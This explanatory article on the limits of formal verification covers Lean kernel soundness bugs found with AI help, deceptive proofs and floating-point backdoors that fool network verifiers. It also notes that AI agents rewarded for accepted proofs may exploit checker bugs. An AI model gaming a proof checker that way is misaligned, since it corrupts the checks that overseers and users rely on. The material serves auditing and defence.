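| Many core modules of ML-KEM and ML-DSA | Proved, using hax and F* | Kobeissi's four errors in specifications and proofs |
| Older algorithms from HACL*, an earlier verified library | Proved in F*, then translated to Rust by a research tool | Errors in the HACL* specifications on two occasions, after which the developers changed the code and proofs |
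| Wrappers around the verified code | Neither; Cryspen reviews and tests them | The AES-GCM crash |
| Substitutes for special processor instructions | Neither | The wrong SHA-3 hashes |
| Rust compiler, system libraries, hax and F* | Trusted | The gaps in hax that Kobeissi demonstrated |

The reviewer can then follow one hostile input through the list. For example, the unverified wrapper passes a tampered AES-GCM message to the verified function, which correctly returns an error to the wrapper, and the program then crashes. The wrapper's handling of the error is enough for the attack to succeed, even if verified code does almost all of the calculation.

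The list also has to match the customer's installation, because it may be right for one processor or set of compiler options and wrong for another. The SHA-3 bug affected only machines without the special instructions, and the nonce bug behaved differently in the debug and release versions.

Gunton takes this approach to Succinct's announcement about its zero-knowledge system, SP1 Hypercube. He first lists what a reader has to trust, including the formal description of the RISC-V processor, the tools that translate that description and Succinct's code into Lean, any later processing, and the theorem statements with their axioms. If all of that is sound, he writes, the announcement means that Lean proofs exist for "a number of" SP1's constraints, the equations that are supposed to reproduce the processor's behaviour. A buyer therefore can't assume that the proofs cover every constraint.

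### How to estimate the covered share

The simplest measure is a fraction:

$$\text{coverage for property } P = \frac{\text{lines of shipped code covered by a checked proof of } P}{\text{all lines of shipped code}}$$

According to Bhargavan's figures, HACL*'s developers wrote 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. HACL* also includes 1,800 lines of unverified C, known as stubs. If the tool translates faithfully, the proof of memory safety and correct results therefore covers roughly 98.7 percent of the code, or 135,000 of 136,800 lines.

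That is an excellent score, but the share of code left uncovered is a poor estimate of how much risk is left uncovered. Here the missing 1.3 percent mattered a great deal. Bhargavan reports that in nine years of use, the developers twice found errors in the specifications, while users more commonly found bugs in the stubs.

A vendor can inflate the fraction in several ways:

- It can count lines of proof source. Using the 245,000 lines of F* for HACL* would raise the score to 99.3 percent, although customers never run those lines.
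- It can count only the verified component. If an app of one million lines includes all of HACL*'s generated code, the proofs cover 13.5 percent of the app.
- It can leave out the property. Coverage of libcrux for resistance to timing attacks, for example, is zero.
- It can count old proofs. A proof that nobody has rerun since the code changed should not count at all.

The denominator should also include software that the product needs but the vendor didn't write. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, found in the lean-zip experiment. People hope verification will rule out this kind of memory error. The runtime comes with Lean, so a reviewer who counted only the lines written for lean-zip would have left the faulty code out of the denominator.

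## Can the proof checker be wrong, and how can an outsider rerun the check?

Lean's official proof checker depends on the same runtime in which the lean-zip experiment exposed a buffer overflow. A bug there, or in the checker's own code, could cause the checker to accept a false theorem. In the summer of 2026, people working with AI models found several such bugs and built false proofs that Lean accepted. Lean's developers quickly fixed the bugs, which probably never affected ordinary mathematics. But anyone who relies on an AI-written proof should have somebody rerun the check with current software.

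### Why trust rests on the kernel

Lean is too large and too frequently updated for any outsider to inspect in full, but they only need to inspect the kernel, the part that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel is small enough that one person wrote a rival, nanoda, from scratch. Lean can also export a finished proof as a text file, so a second kernel can check it without using any of Lean's code. In June 2026, Lean (2026) listed the official kernel, written in C++, alongside nanoda and nanobruijn, in Rust, and lean4lean, in Lean.

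In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) argues that Lean's kernel contains too much. Paulson developed the proof assistant Isabelle, which follows an older design by Robin Milner. In that design, the programming language ensures that only the kernel's code can create a theorem, so the system doesn't need to store proofs for later checking. Paulson compares storing them to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown. His essay was prompted by a case in which both the kernel and the later check failed.

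### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeating a simple procedure on any positive whole number always leads to 1. The procedure halves the number if it is even, and multiplies it by three and adds one if it is odd.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true, and reported the bug. Any statement follows from "False", so the same bug could also have been used to "prove" the conjecture. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers pushed a fix one hour after the report and released a corrected version the same day.

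The bug was in how the kernel handled certain data types defined in terms of other data types. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified copy of it. The copy left out any parameter that played no part in the definition, so the kernel never checked what the author had entered for it. Ordinary Lean source code couldn't exploit this, because an earlier stage of Lean catches the invalid entry. The false proof bypassed that stage by using a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel. De Moura calls the bug a mistake in the kernel's code and says Lean's underlying logic is unaffected.

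Nanoda had the check that the official kernel lacked, but a week-old version still accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had already reported that bug, and the current version no longer had it. The false proof got past both checkers because the part that Lean's kernel never inspected contained an expression that the old nanoda wrongly allowed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI model had seen Chen's report.

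Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel, because its developer had copied that part of the design. A second kernel is useful only if someone wrote it independently, and the user has to keep it up to date. Lean (2026) told anyone who checks possibly malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

### The other bugs of that summer

Another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had come to light a few days earlier. Lean (2026) released a fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, an attacker had to run hostile code in the same process as the kernel, and such code already had cruder ways to make Lean accept a bad proof. The exploit couldn't get a bad proof past comparator, Lean's official tool for judging untrusted proofs.

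In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more. Lean (2026) describes them in the notes for its 21 August release.

| Fixed | What went wrong | Who found it | What would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A definition could refer to variables that nothing had defined | Hulin, with GPT-5.6 Sol | Comparator |
| 28 July | An unused parameter escaped checking (the Collatz bug) | Kumar, with AI assistance | An up-to-date nanoda |
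| 21 August | Whether two expressions counted as equal could depend on which comparisons came before | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda |
| 21 August | The kernel skipped a safeguard when it met a malformed expression | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Probably lean4lean; nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | A counter in the runtime overflowed and corrupted memory | Selsam, with OpenAI's models | Nanoda, or any kernel that doesn't use Lean's runtime |

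Lean (2026) lists further repairs in a release of 10 August, which brings the total to at least eight soundness faults in about a month. That is few for software that AI models were attacking, but too many to treat the kernel as infallible.

In July, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. The August bugs provide a partial counterexample. An OpenAI agent built two false proofs from the equality bug, and nanoda rejected both. But people already knew those proofs were false when they tried them on nanoda, and nanoda accepted the false proof based on the skipped safeguard. Checking a proof with a second kernel therefore helps, and adding a third helps more.

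According to Lean (2026), all three August bugs require deliberately constructed input. A mathematician writing an honest proof is very unlikely to trigger one. An AI agent rewarded for every accepted proof is more likely to, because it may search for whatever the kernel will accept. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit the checker, and it puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the malicious group. That is a sensible default even if most of them are honest.

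### How reliable the kernels are now

Lean 4.35.0, released in October 2026, comes with four extra kernels. One of them, con-leche, is the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proven consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Anthropic's Claude wrote the program and the proof under close supervision by Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche can't accept a proof of "False" unless set theory is inconsistent, which hardly any mathematician expects.

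That theorem rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's own code, but Lean's compiler and runtime could still have bugs. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would get past both checkers only if it exploited a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching bug in Rust's.

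Lean's official kernel checked the proof about con-leche. Con-leche's code is also a test file in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that runs competing kernels on the same files. One of those kernels, nanoda, accepts the code in about 85 seconds, so the check is less circular than it may sound.

Con-leche can also check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds. This is probably the best evidence that the summer's bugs did not affect ordinary results. If a Mathlib theorem had depended on one of those bugs, a kernel without that bug should have rejected it.

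Breitner announced the Arena in January 2026. By February it had exposed problems in nanoda and lean4lean, which their developers fixed (Breitner, 2026, *Lean Kernel Arena*). In late November, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanoda"* page showed that nanoda had rejected all 97 invalid test files and accepted 148 of the 150 valid ones. It failed to process the other two, which is inconvenient but harmless. The score is weaker evidence about undiscovered bugs, since many of the tests exist because somebody had already thought of the fault.

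### False proofs that need no kernel bug

Security researchers at Trail of Bits published a screenshot in which Lean seemed to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem a few lines long. Their article *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the kernel was not at fault. Lean has a function that extracts a piece of a text. For an extremely distant position, the function's logical definition returned an empty text, but the compiled version returned the whole original. The "proof" used these two results to derive a contradiction, then used the contradiction to derive Fermat's theorem.

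The trick depends on native evaluation, an option that runs compiled code and accepts the result as an axiom without the kernel repeating the calculation. Lean's list of axioms for the theorem therefore showed one entry beyond the standard three. A reader who looked only at the check marks in the editor would have missed it. Lean's developers merged a first fix about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch five days later.

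Other misleading files need other checks. In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, one honest and six deceptive. Five of the six appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other appears to show that 1 is prime. All seven build without an error. Listing the axioms exposed two of the deceptive files. A third made Lean skip the kernel, and only running the stored proof through a kernel exposed it. The remaining three changed the meaning of symbols or definitions in the statement. Every kernel correctly accepted them because the statements were true under the altered meanings.

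The way a proof reaches the checker also matters. *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (Hanson, January 2026) placed a malformed number directly in Lean's memory, where the kernel's fast arithmetic gave contradictory results about its size. The resulting "proof" of Fermat's theorem used only a standard axiom. It passed two rechecking tools, lean4checker and SafeVerify, because both read Lean's compiled files, which preserved the malformed number. Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the number into an ordinary one, so the proof failed. Henrik Böving, one of comparator's developers, suspects that similar tricks would work on Rocq.

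### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

An outsider can rerun a check only if the company publishes the files. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. It withdrew three the next day, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and the other two used that manuscript's construction. OpenAI also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair a proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he suspected people would find more errors.

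According to the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and none of the three withdrawn ones did. This alone is weak evidence for Lean, because the three withdrawals go back to a single error and a manuscript picked at random had a 55 percent chance of having no code. The better argument is that a kernel rejects a step with the wrong sign. A specialist has to follow the whole argument to find such an error in a manuscript without code, but a computer can check for it where the code covers the result.

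The code doesn't always cover the result. Of 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but narrower result. OpenAI described the files only as code that accompanied the papers, but a journalist who wrote that Lean had checked 45 percent of the papers would be claiming too much.

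OpenAI's December 2026 release of six papers had a similar gap. The papers concern spaces that have the same topology as a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. The Lean proof establishes that one such space exists, which is enough to disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean theorem doesn't cover the papers' further claim that there are infinitely many.

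### How to rerun the check

The Xena Project post lists four questions for readers of Lean code: whether the formal statement matches the advertised one, whether the code compiles, which axioms it uses, and whether a second kernel also accepts it. When the post appeared in mid-November, nobody had yet systematically checked all four for OpenAI's release, though its author had no reason to expect a failure. The procedure below splits these questions into seven steps. The times are rough estimates for a moderate-sized project, except where a source is named.

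The first step is to get the complete proof code at a fixed revision, along with the exact versions of Lean and every library it uses. If a company refuses to supply these, outsiders can't confirm that the proof exists. Versions matter because Lean changes quickly. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's review of the 26 Lean files behind its own claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but two of the files no longer compiled under the newest Lean. Anyone who can use a code repository can do this step in under an hour.

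**2. The outsider rebuilds the code from scratch**, after deleting any compiled files that came with it. This should happen on a disposable virtual machine, because building a Lean project can run any program its author put there. A programmer can usually do this in an afternoon, but a very large proof needs a very powerful computer. The Xena Project post describes how Anthropic asked its author to look at 13 million lines of code for Fermat's Last Theorem, and his own machine ran out of memory. The code compiled on a machine Anthropic then lent him, which had 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Rute (2025) observes that many AI-written proofs from amateurs don't compile at all, so this step alone rules out many claims.

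**3. The outsider compares the final statement with the advertised one.** This means reading the main theorem, and every definition it uses, beside the press release or paper. The reader must know both Lean and the subject. The comparison may take an hour for a sorting program, but far longer for some mathematics. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the meaning of its theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. A kernel cannot make this comparison. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, wrote a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture, and all six kernels accepted its proof, which was valid.

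**4. List the axioms.** Typing `#print axioms` and the theorem's name lists the axioms the proof uses, which takes seconds. A beginner can compare the output with the three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. The entry `sorryAx` means the proof is unfinished, and an entry containing `native_decide` or `trustCompiler` means the proof relies on compiled code. The vendor should explain and justify any other axiom. Rute thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Some changes to the list are harmless, though. Artificial Wasteland found a one-line proof that gained `Classical.choice` when Lean went from version 4.35.0 to 4.36.0, although the theorem's meaning stayed the same.

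**5. A programmer can search the code for placeholders and switched-off checks in a few minutes.** The search terms are `sorry`, `axiom`, `native_decide`, `implemented_by` (which substitutes different code when a function runs) and `debug.skipKernelTC` (which tells Lean to skip the kernel). A match needs a closer look but isn't always a fault. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, notes that in an earlier OpenAI release of ten results, `sorry` appeared only in files meant for comparator, where it belongs. Finding no matches doesn't prove much, since a determined cheat can disguise the words.

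**6. The outsider runs comparator.** They write the theorem's statement in a "challenge" file, with "sorry" in place of the proof, and list the permitted axioms. Comparator builds this file and the vendor's file in a sandbox and exports both as text. It checks that the statement and all the definitions it depends on are identical in the two files and that the vendor's proof uses only the permitted axioms, then runs the proof through the kernel. Someone used to the Linux command line can set this up in an hour or two, but writing the statement takes the same expertise as reading it in step 3.

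The instructions for Lean's *Comparator* require a machine on which nobody has compiled the vendor's proof before, because hostile code could have altered the challenge file. The outsider therefore needs a fresh virtual machine, separate from the one used in step 2. The challenge also shouldn't leave any definition for the vendor to fill in, unless a person reviews what the vendor writes. For example, if the challenge asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, a vendor could define its answer as "the Riemann hypothesis" and then correctly prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to the answer.

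**7. Running a second kernel.** Comparator can use nanoda as well as the official kernel. Lean 4.35.0 and later also have the command `lake check --paranoid`, which rechecks a project with all four extra kernels and with a version of the official one that stops if its memory becomes corrupted. The computing time is modest. The Arena's copy of nanoda needs 16 minutes for all of Mathlib, and most commercial proofs are probably smaller. The outsider should use the latest version of each kernel, because the false Collatz proof got past a copy of nanoda that was only a week out of date.

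For most projects, one programmer can do every step except step 3 in a day or two, without knowing how to prove a theorem. A buyer with a small budget should therefore spend most of it on an expert who can read the statement.

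## What can be proved about a neural network?

A neural network is a program, but most of its behaviour comes from its weights (also called parameters), which are numbers set by training rather than by hand. An image classifier contains no line of code that defines a stop sign, and nobody has a precise definition to use as a specification. Researchers therefore mostly prove that a small enough change to a picture leaves the answer the same, because this doesn't require such a definition.

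### Local robustness

A classifier gives every possible label a score and picks the label with the highest one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, calls the answer for an input *x* robust if every input within distance ε of *x* gets the same label:

$$\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \lVert x - x' \rVert \le \varepsilon,\quad \text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x)$$

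"Distance" can mean the largest change to any one pixel value or ordinary Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all the pixel values. The same ε allows very different changes under the two definitions, so a company has to state which one its claim uses.

As with sorting, there are far too many cases to test them all. Each colour picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small test images, consists of 3,072 values between 0 and 255. If each value can move up or down by up to two, the number of variants of one picture has more than 2,000 digits.

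Local robustness is still a weak property. A network that labels everything "cat" is robust at every input, and if a network mislabels a picture, a robustness proof shows that it mislabels all the near-identical ones too. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network labels correctly and provably robustly. Each proof covers only the pictures within a set distance of one test picture, so a new photograph needs a new proof. A sticker on a stop sign changes a few pixels by a lot, which usually puts the picture outside that distance.

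### Interval bounds, worked by hand

The simplest way to prove robustness is to replace each input by a range and work out what range the output can have. Take a tiny network with two inputs, *a* and *b*:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - \text{ReLU}(a-b)$$

ReLU, a common building block, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a positive *y* means "stop sign", *a* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *b* lies between 0.4 and 0.6.

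The sum *a* + *b* is at least 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and at most 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7. The difference *a* − *b* is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. Both ranges are positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The output *y* is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4. Because *y* is always positive, the label is "stop sign" for every allowed input.

The true range is narrower. Both ReLUs leave their inputs unchanged, so *y* = (*a* + *b*) − (*a* − *b*) = 2*b*, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. The calculation reached 0.6 by using *a* = 0.9 in one half of the formula and *a* = 1.1 in the other, although *a* has only one value at a time. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call this the dependency problem and note that it can make the bounds for a complex function far too wide.

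Loose bounds are safe, but they can fail to prove properties that are true. If the label required *y* to be above 0.7, interval bounds could not prove that it is, even though it is. A sound tool then returns "unknown", which is not evidence of a fault in the network.

Tools can tighten the bounds by splitting the problem into pieces. The bounds give *y* in [0.7, 1.3] both when *a* is in [0.9, 1.0] and when *a* is in [1.0, 1.1]. More pieces bring the bounds closer to the true range, but a network with thousands of inputs and neurons can need an enormous number of them. Tools can also carry formulas such as 2*b* through the network instead of ranges, and the best tools combine this with splitting.

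A much faster method bounds how quickly the scores can change as the picture changes. Suppose the winning label leads by 3 points, and the lead can shrink by at most 5 points per unit of distance from the original picture. This limit of 5 is called a Lipschitz constant. Within a distance of 0.5, the lead can shrink by at most 2.5 points, so the label cannot change. Murray's check of this type takes milliseconds per picture, but the constant is often far too high to be useful unless the designers built the network for this kind of check.

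### How large the verified networks are

An annual competition provides the best public record of what these tools can do. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of them, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

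Many of the properties concern small pixel changes, but some are closer to engineering requirements. One set of problems uses 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only five inputs, so a tool can cover a large part of the situations an aircraft might meet. In other problems, the tool checks whether a network that predicts electricity flows keeps violations of the grid's limits within a tolerance, or whether a network that finds records in a database stays within an error bound.

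Most of the networks are small by current standards. The collision-avoidance networks have about 13,000 parameters each. The largest network in the competition, an image classifier called VGG-16, has 138 million. It appears in only 18 problems, some of which change a single pixel.

A "proved" verdict in this competition is weaker evidence than a proof accepted by Lean's kernel, because the tools don't have to produce a proof that a separate program can check. The organisers call such proofs a long-term goal. Usually nobody knows the right answer in advance. When two tools give conflicting results, the organisers accept the reported violation only if it comes with a valid counterexample, so a false "proved" can stand if nobody finds one. Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for the winner. They list none for the runner-up,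 Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's coding agent.

Training for robustness also lowers accuracy. One of the competition's networks, trained to be certifiable, labels 83.5 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. Its certified accuracy is 66 percent when every pixel value may change by up to two steps. A network of the same design, trained for changes of up to eight steps, labels 57 percent correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35 percent.

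A network's size alone does not prevent certification. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) certified image classifiers with one to two billion parameters by designing them around the Lipschitz check. They restricted the weights so that no layer could magnify a change in its input. They also left out attention, which language models use to relate words to one another, because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. A company can't apply this method to a chatbot it has already trained.

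### What this means for language models

Attention is a large part of why language models are hard to verify. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, studied single attention heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 144 of them. Each head compares a "query" from one word with "keys" from others. A computer can find the exact worst case efficiently if the query is fixed, but if the query can vary too, the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Ataei's bounds were typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of the usual tools, but they cover only the output of one head and don't determine which word the model produces next.

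*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies that the next word predicted by the whole of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) won't change under tiny shifts in the numbers that represent the text. Real users, however, replace whole words. The certificates also depend on a measured quantity multiplied by a safety factor, which may be sensible engineering but isn't a strict proof. With a factor of 1.5, two certified predictions changed under attack, so the researchers raised it to 2.

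The competition's language problem, safeNLP, shows how much a proof can leave out. One of its classifiers is meant to recognise when a person asks a chatbot whether it is human. A separate, larger AI model turns each sentence into numbers, and the proofs cover only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters and reads 30 of those numbers. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence, treated the numbers for each rewording as a point, and drew the smallest box containing those points. The task is to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A rewording they didn't generate may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

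Researchers have proved a different type of statement about much larger AI models. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's reply to one fixed prompt passes a fixed check, such as containing no private email address. A language model gives a probability for each possible next word, so BEAVER can build a tree of replies, always extending the most probable unfinished one. Suppose the finished replies that pass have a total probability of 0.62, those that fail have 0.25, and the remaining 0.13 is unexplored. The probability of passing then lies between 0.62 and 0.75, because the unexplored replies could all fail or all pass.

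This method works on AI models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and is particularly good at showing that risk is high. Wadhwa and colleagues checked a random sample of hostile instructions and found with 95 percent confidence that, for every AI model and task they tried, at least 42 percent of the hostile contexts they drew from were risky. But each bound holds only for the exact wording of one prompt, so a customer who changes a word needs a new calculation.

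| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Collision-avoidance networks (Ladner and colleagues) | About 13,000 | Advice stays within a rule over ranges of aircraft positions and speeds |
| VGG-16 image classifier (Ladner and colleagues) | 138 million | Label survives small pixel changes |
| LipNeXt image classifiers (Hu and colleagues) | 1 to 2 billion | Label survives changes of limited Euclidean size |
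| GPT-2 small (Ataei) | 124 million | Limit on the output of one attention head |
| Five language models (Wadhwa and colleagues) | 4 to 70 billion | Bounds on the chance that replies to one prompt pass one check |

### Proofs about exact numbers, networks that round

Most verifiers model a network as calculating with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a limited number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 is rounded to 2²⁴. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats.

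In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), Jia and Rinard started from synthetic inputs and used floating-point errors to find inputs for which a verifier's robustness claims were false. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reported failures within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on how they are run. They took a network that reads handwritten digits and added a neuron that calculates a sum like the one above. In one version, the network labelled 98.11 percent of test digits correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. Another version detected the order of the additions. On the same type of graphics processor with the same software, it scored 98.11 percent when it received ten pictures at a time and 0.11 percent when it received one. All eight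 verifiers they tested missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

Murray examined a certifier that he and two colleagues had earlier formally verified, and that does its own calculations in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained, unaltered networks, an attack at the usual distances found no false certificates. Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to each value in its last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in floating point, adding the large numbers rounds away the last digits of the small ones, and the cancellation doesn't restore them. The certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures for the altered network, and the attack showed that at least 24 of those certificates were false. For an altered network on CIFAR-10, at least 370 were false, or 7.9 percent.

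Rounding is therefore a minor worry if the buyer trusts whoever trained the network, but a serious one if the weights came from a stranger. Murray's remedy is a new check that requires the winning label to lead by enough to cover both the largest possible rounding error and the change in the input. The method's theory is proved in Rocq, but the Python program that applies it is unverified.

In principle, engineers could avoid the gap by verifying the network's actual code. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), Manino, Farias and colleagues tested eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 pieces of network code, for networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11 percent, a wrong one for 3 percent, and no verdict for the rest.

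### Differential privacy and VaultGemma

Some guarantees about neural networks are statistical, and the best developed of these concerns training data. Language models can memorise parts of the text they learn from and repeat them to strangers. Differential privacy limits how much any one piece of training data can affect the result. Let *D* be a set of training data, and let *D*′ be the same set with one piece blanked out. If *M*(*D*) is the AI model that training on *D* produces, then for every set *S* of possible results:

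$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

The same must hold with *D* and *D*′ swapped. This ε measures possible leakage and is unrelated to the distance ε in robustness. A smaller ε gives more privacy. δ is a small allowance for cases where the main limit fails.

Google released VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters, in 2025. Its technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one in nine billion. Since *e*² is about 7.4, including a particular piece of text can make any result at most 7.4 times as likely, apart from the tiny δ. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a certain letter was in the training data. Studying VaultGemma can justify raising that estimate to about 7 percent at most, or from 50 percent to about 88 percent. These limits hold even against someone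 who knows all the other training data, and real attackers will usually learn much less.

The protected unit is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which is roughly several hundred words. If the same fact appears in *k* sequences, removing it means blanking *k* of them, and each step can multiply the probability by another 7.4:

$$\left(e^{2}\right)^{k} = e^{2k}$$

If a fact appears in two sequences, the factor is about 55. For three sequences it is about 400, and for seven about 1.2 million, while the allowance δ grows too. A limit of 1.2 million is practically no guarantee. The theorem no longer rules out VaultGemma revealing the fact, though the model may still not do so. Repetition is common; a person's address, for example, may appear on dozens of websites. Google's sampling could also include one document up to seven times, though fewer than three times for most sources, and the guarantee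 counts each copy separately.

The report states this limitation, but its introduction describes training without too much influence from "any single document or user's data". A long document or an active user can fill many sequences, so a buyer who read only the introduction would overestimate what the guarantee covers.

To train VaultGemma, Google limited how much each sequence could adjust the AI model, a step called clipping, and then added enough random noise to hide any one sequence's effect. The noise made the model worse. It scored 11 percent on a test of general knowledge, while Google's ordinary model of the same size scored 40 percent. The paper *VaultGemma* compares the model's overall usefulness with that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

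Google also tested VaultGemma for memorisation. It gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether the model continued with the next 50. The model never did, even approximately, while earlier Gemma models without differential privacy sometimes had. This is encouraging evidence about one way of extracting text, but it can't confirm the value of ε.

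Some developers apply differential privacy only when they fine-tune an AI model on a customer's data. This gives a much weaker guarantee than applying it throughout training because, as *VaultGemma* points out, the text from the model's original training has no protection. Calling the whole AI model "private" would then be misleading.

### An audit that refuted a privacy guarantee

A privacy theorem describes a training procedure, and the code may not follow that procedure. *Backpropagation Clipping for Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Stevens, Ngong and colleagues, 2022) reported a training method that read handwritten digits with 98.7 percent accuracy at ε = 0.07, which would be extremely strong privacy. At that setting, one training picture can make any result at most about 7 percent more likely, again apart from δ.

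Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging Differential Privacy*, tested the official code. They trained 100,000 networks on a standard set of digits and another 100,000 on a slightly altered set, then tried to tell which set each network had been trained on. If the guarantee held, they could have done only slightly better than guessing. They did well enough to show that the code did not provide the claimed privacy.

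Small mistakes can cause such failures. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) describes one in a published training method. The method should have clipped each example's adjustment and then divided by the number of examples in the batch, but it divided before clipping. In a batch of 4,096 examples, one example could have up to 4,096 times the influence the noise was meant to hide. The program would still run and produce an accurate network, so ordinary tests would not reveal the error.

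Like other tests, audits can refute a guarantee but not establish it. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) describes a clipping error that destroyed the guarantee, although a standard audit would still have suggested that some privacy remained. A buyer should therefore ask for the privacy proof, the training code and the audit results.

### Randomized smoothing and conformal prediction

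Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee of robustness. The software makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes a vote among the network's answers. A small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so if one label wins by a wide enough margin, no change smaller than a distance given by a formula can alter the vote. The method doesn't require analyzing the network's internals, so it can handle large networks. It assumes that the software draws the noise independently from the stated distribution, and it allows a small chance that the sample of copies was misleading. The guarantee covers only the vote, so it doesn't apply if a vendor runs the network just once per picture to save money.

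Conformal prediction gives a set of answers instead of one, with the set large enough to include the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases. The software runs the network on 999 past cases with known answers and scores each by how badly the right answer fitted the network's output. It takes the 900th lowest score as a cut-off. For a new case, it reports every answer that scores at or below the cut-off.

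This works if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones, which means that shuffling them together would not change the probabilities. A hospital that sets the cut-off using adult patients therefore has no guarantee for children. The 90 percent is also an average, so the method could be right for nearly all common cases and wrong for most rare ones. NNV, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, uses a version of the method for networks that its strict methods can't handle. Such a result offers little assurance against an attacker, who will look for the exceptions.

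### Honesty, helpfulness and misuse

Guarantees of robustness and privacy can't show that a chatbot is honest or helpful. A chatbot that answers every question with the same false sentence is perfectly robust, because no change to the question changes the answer, and perfectly private, because the answer doesn't depend on any training text.

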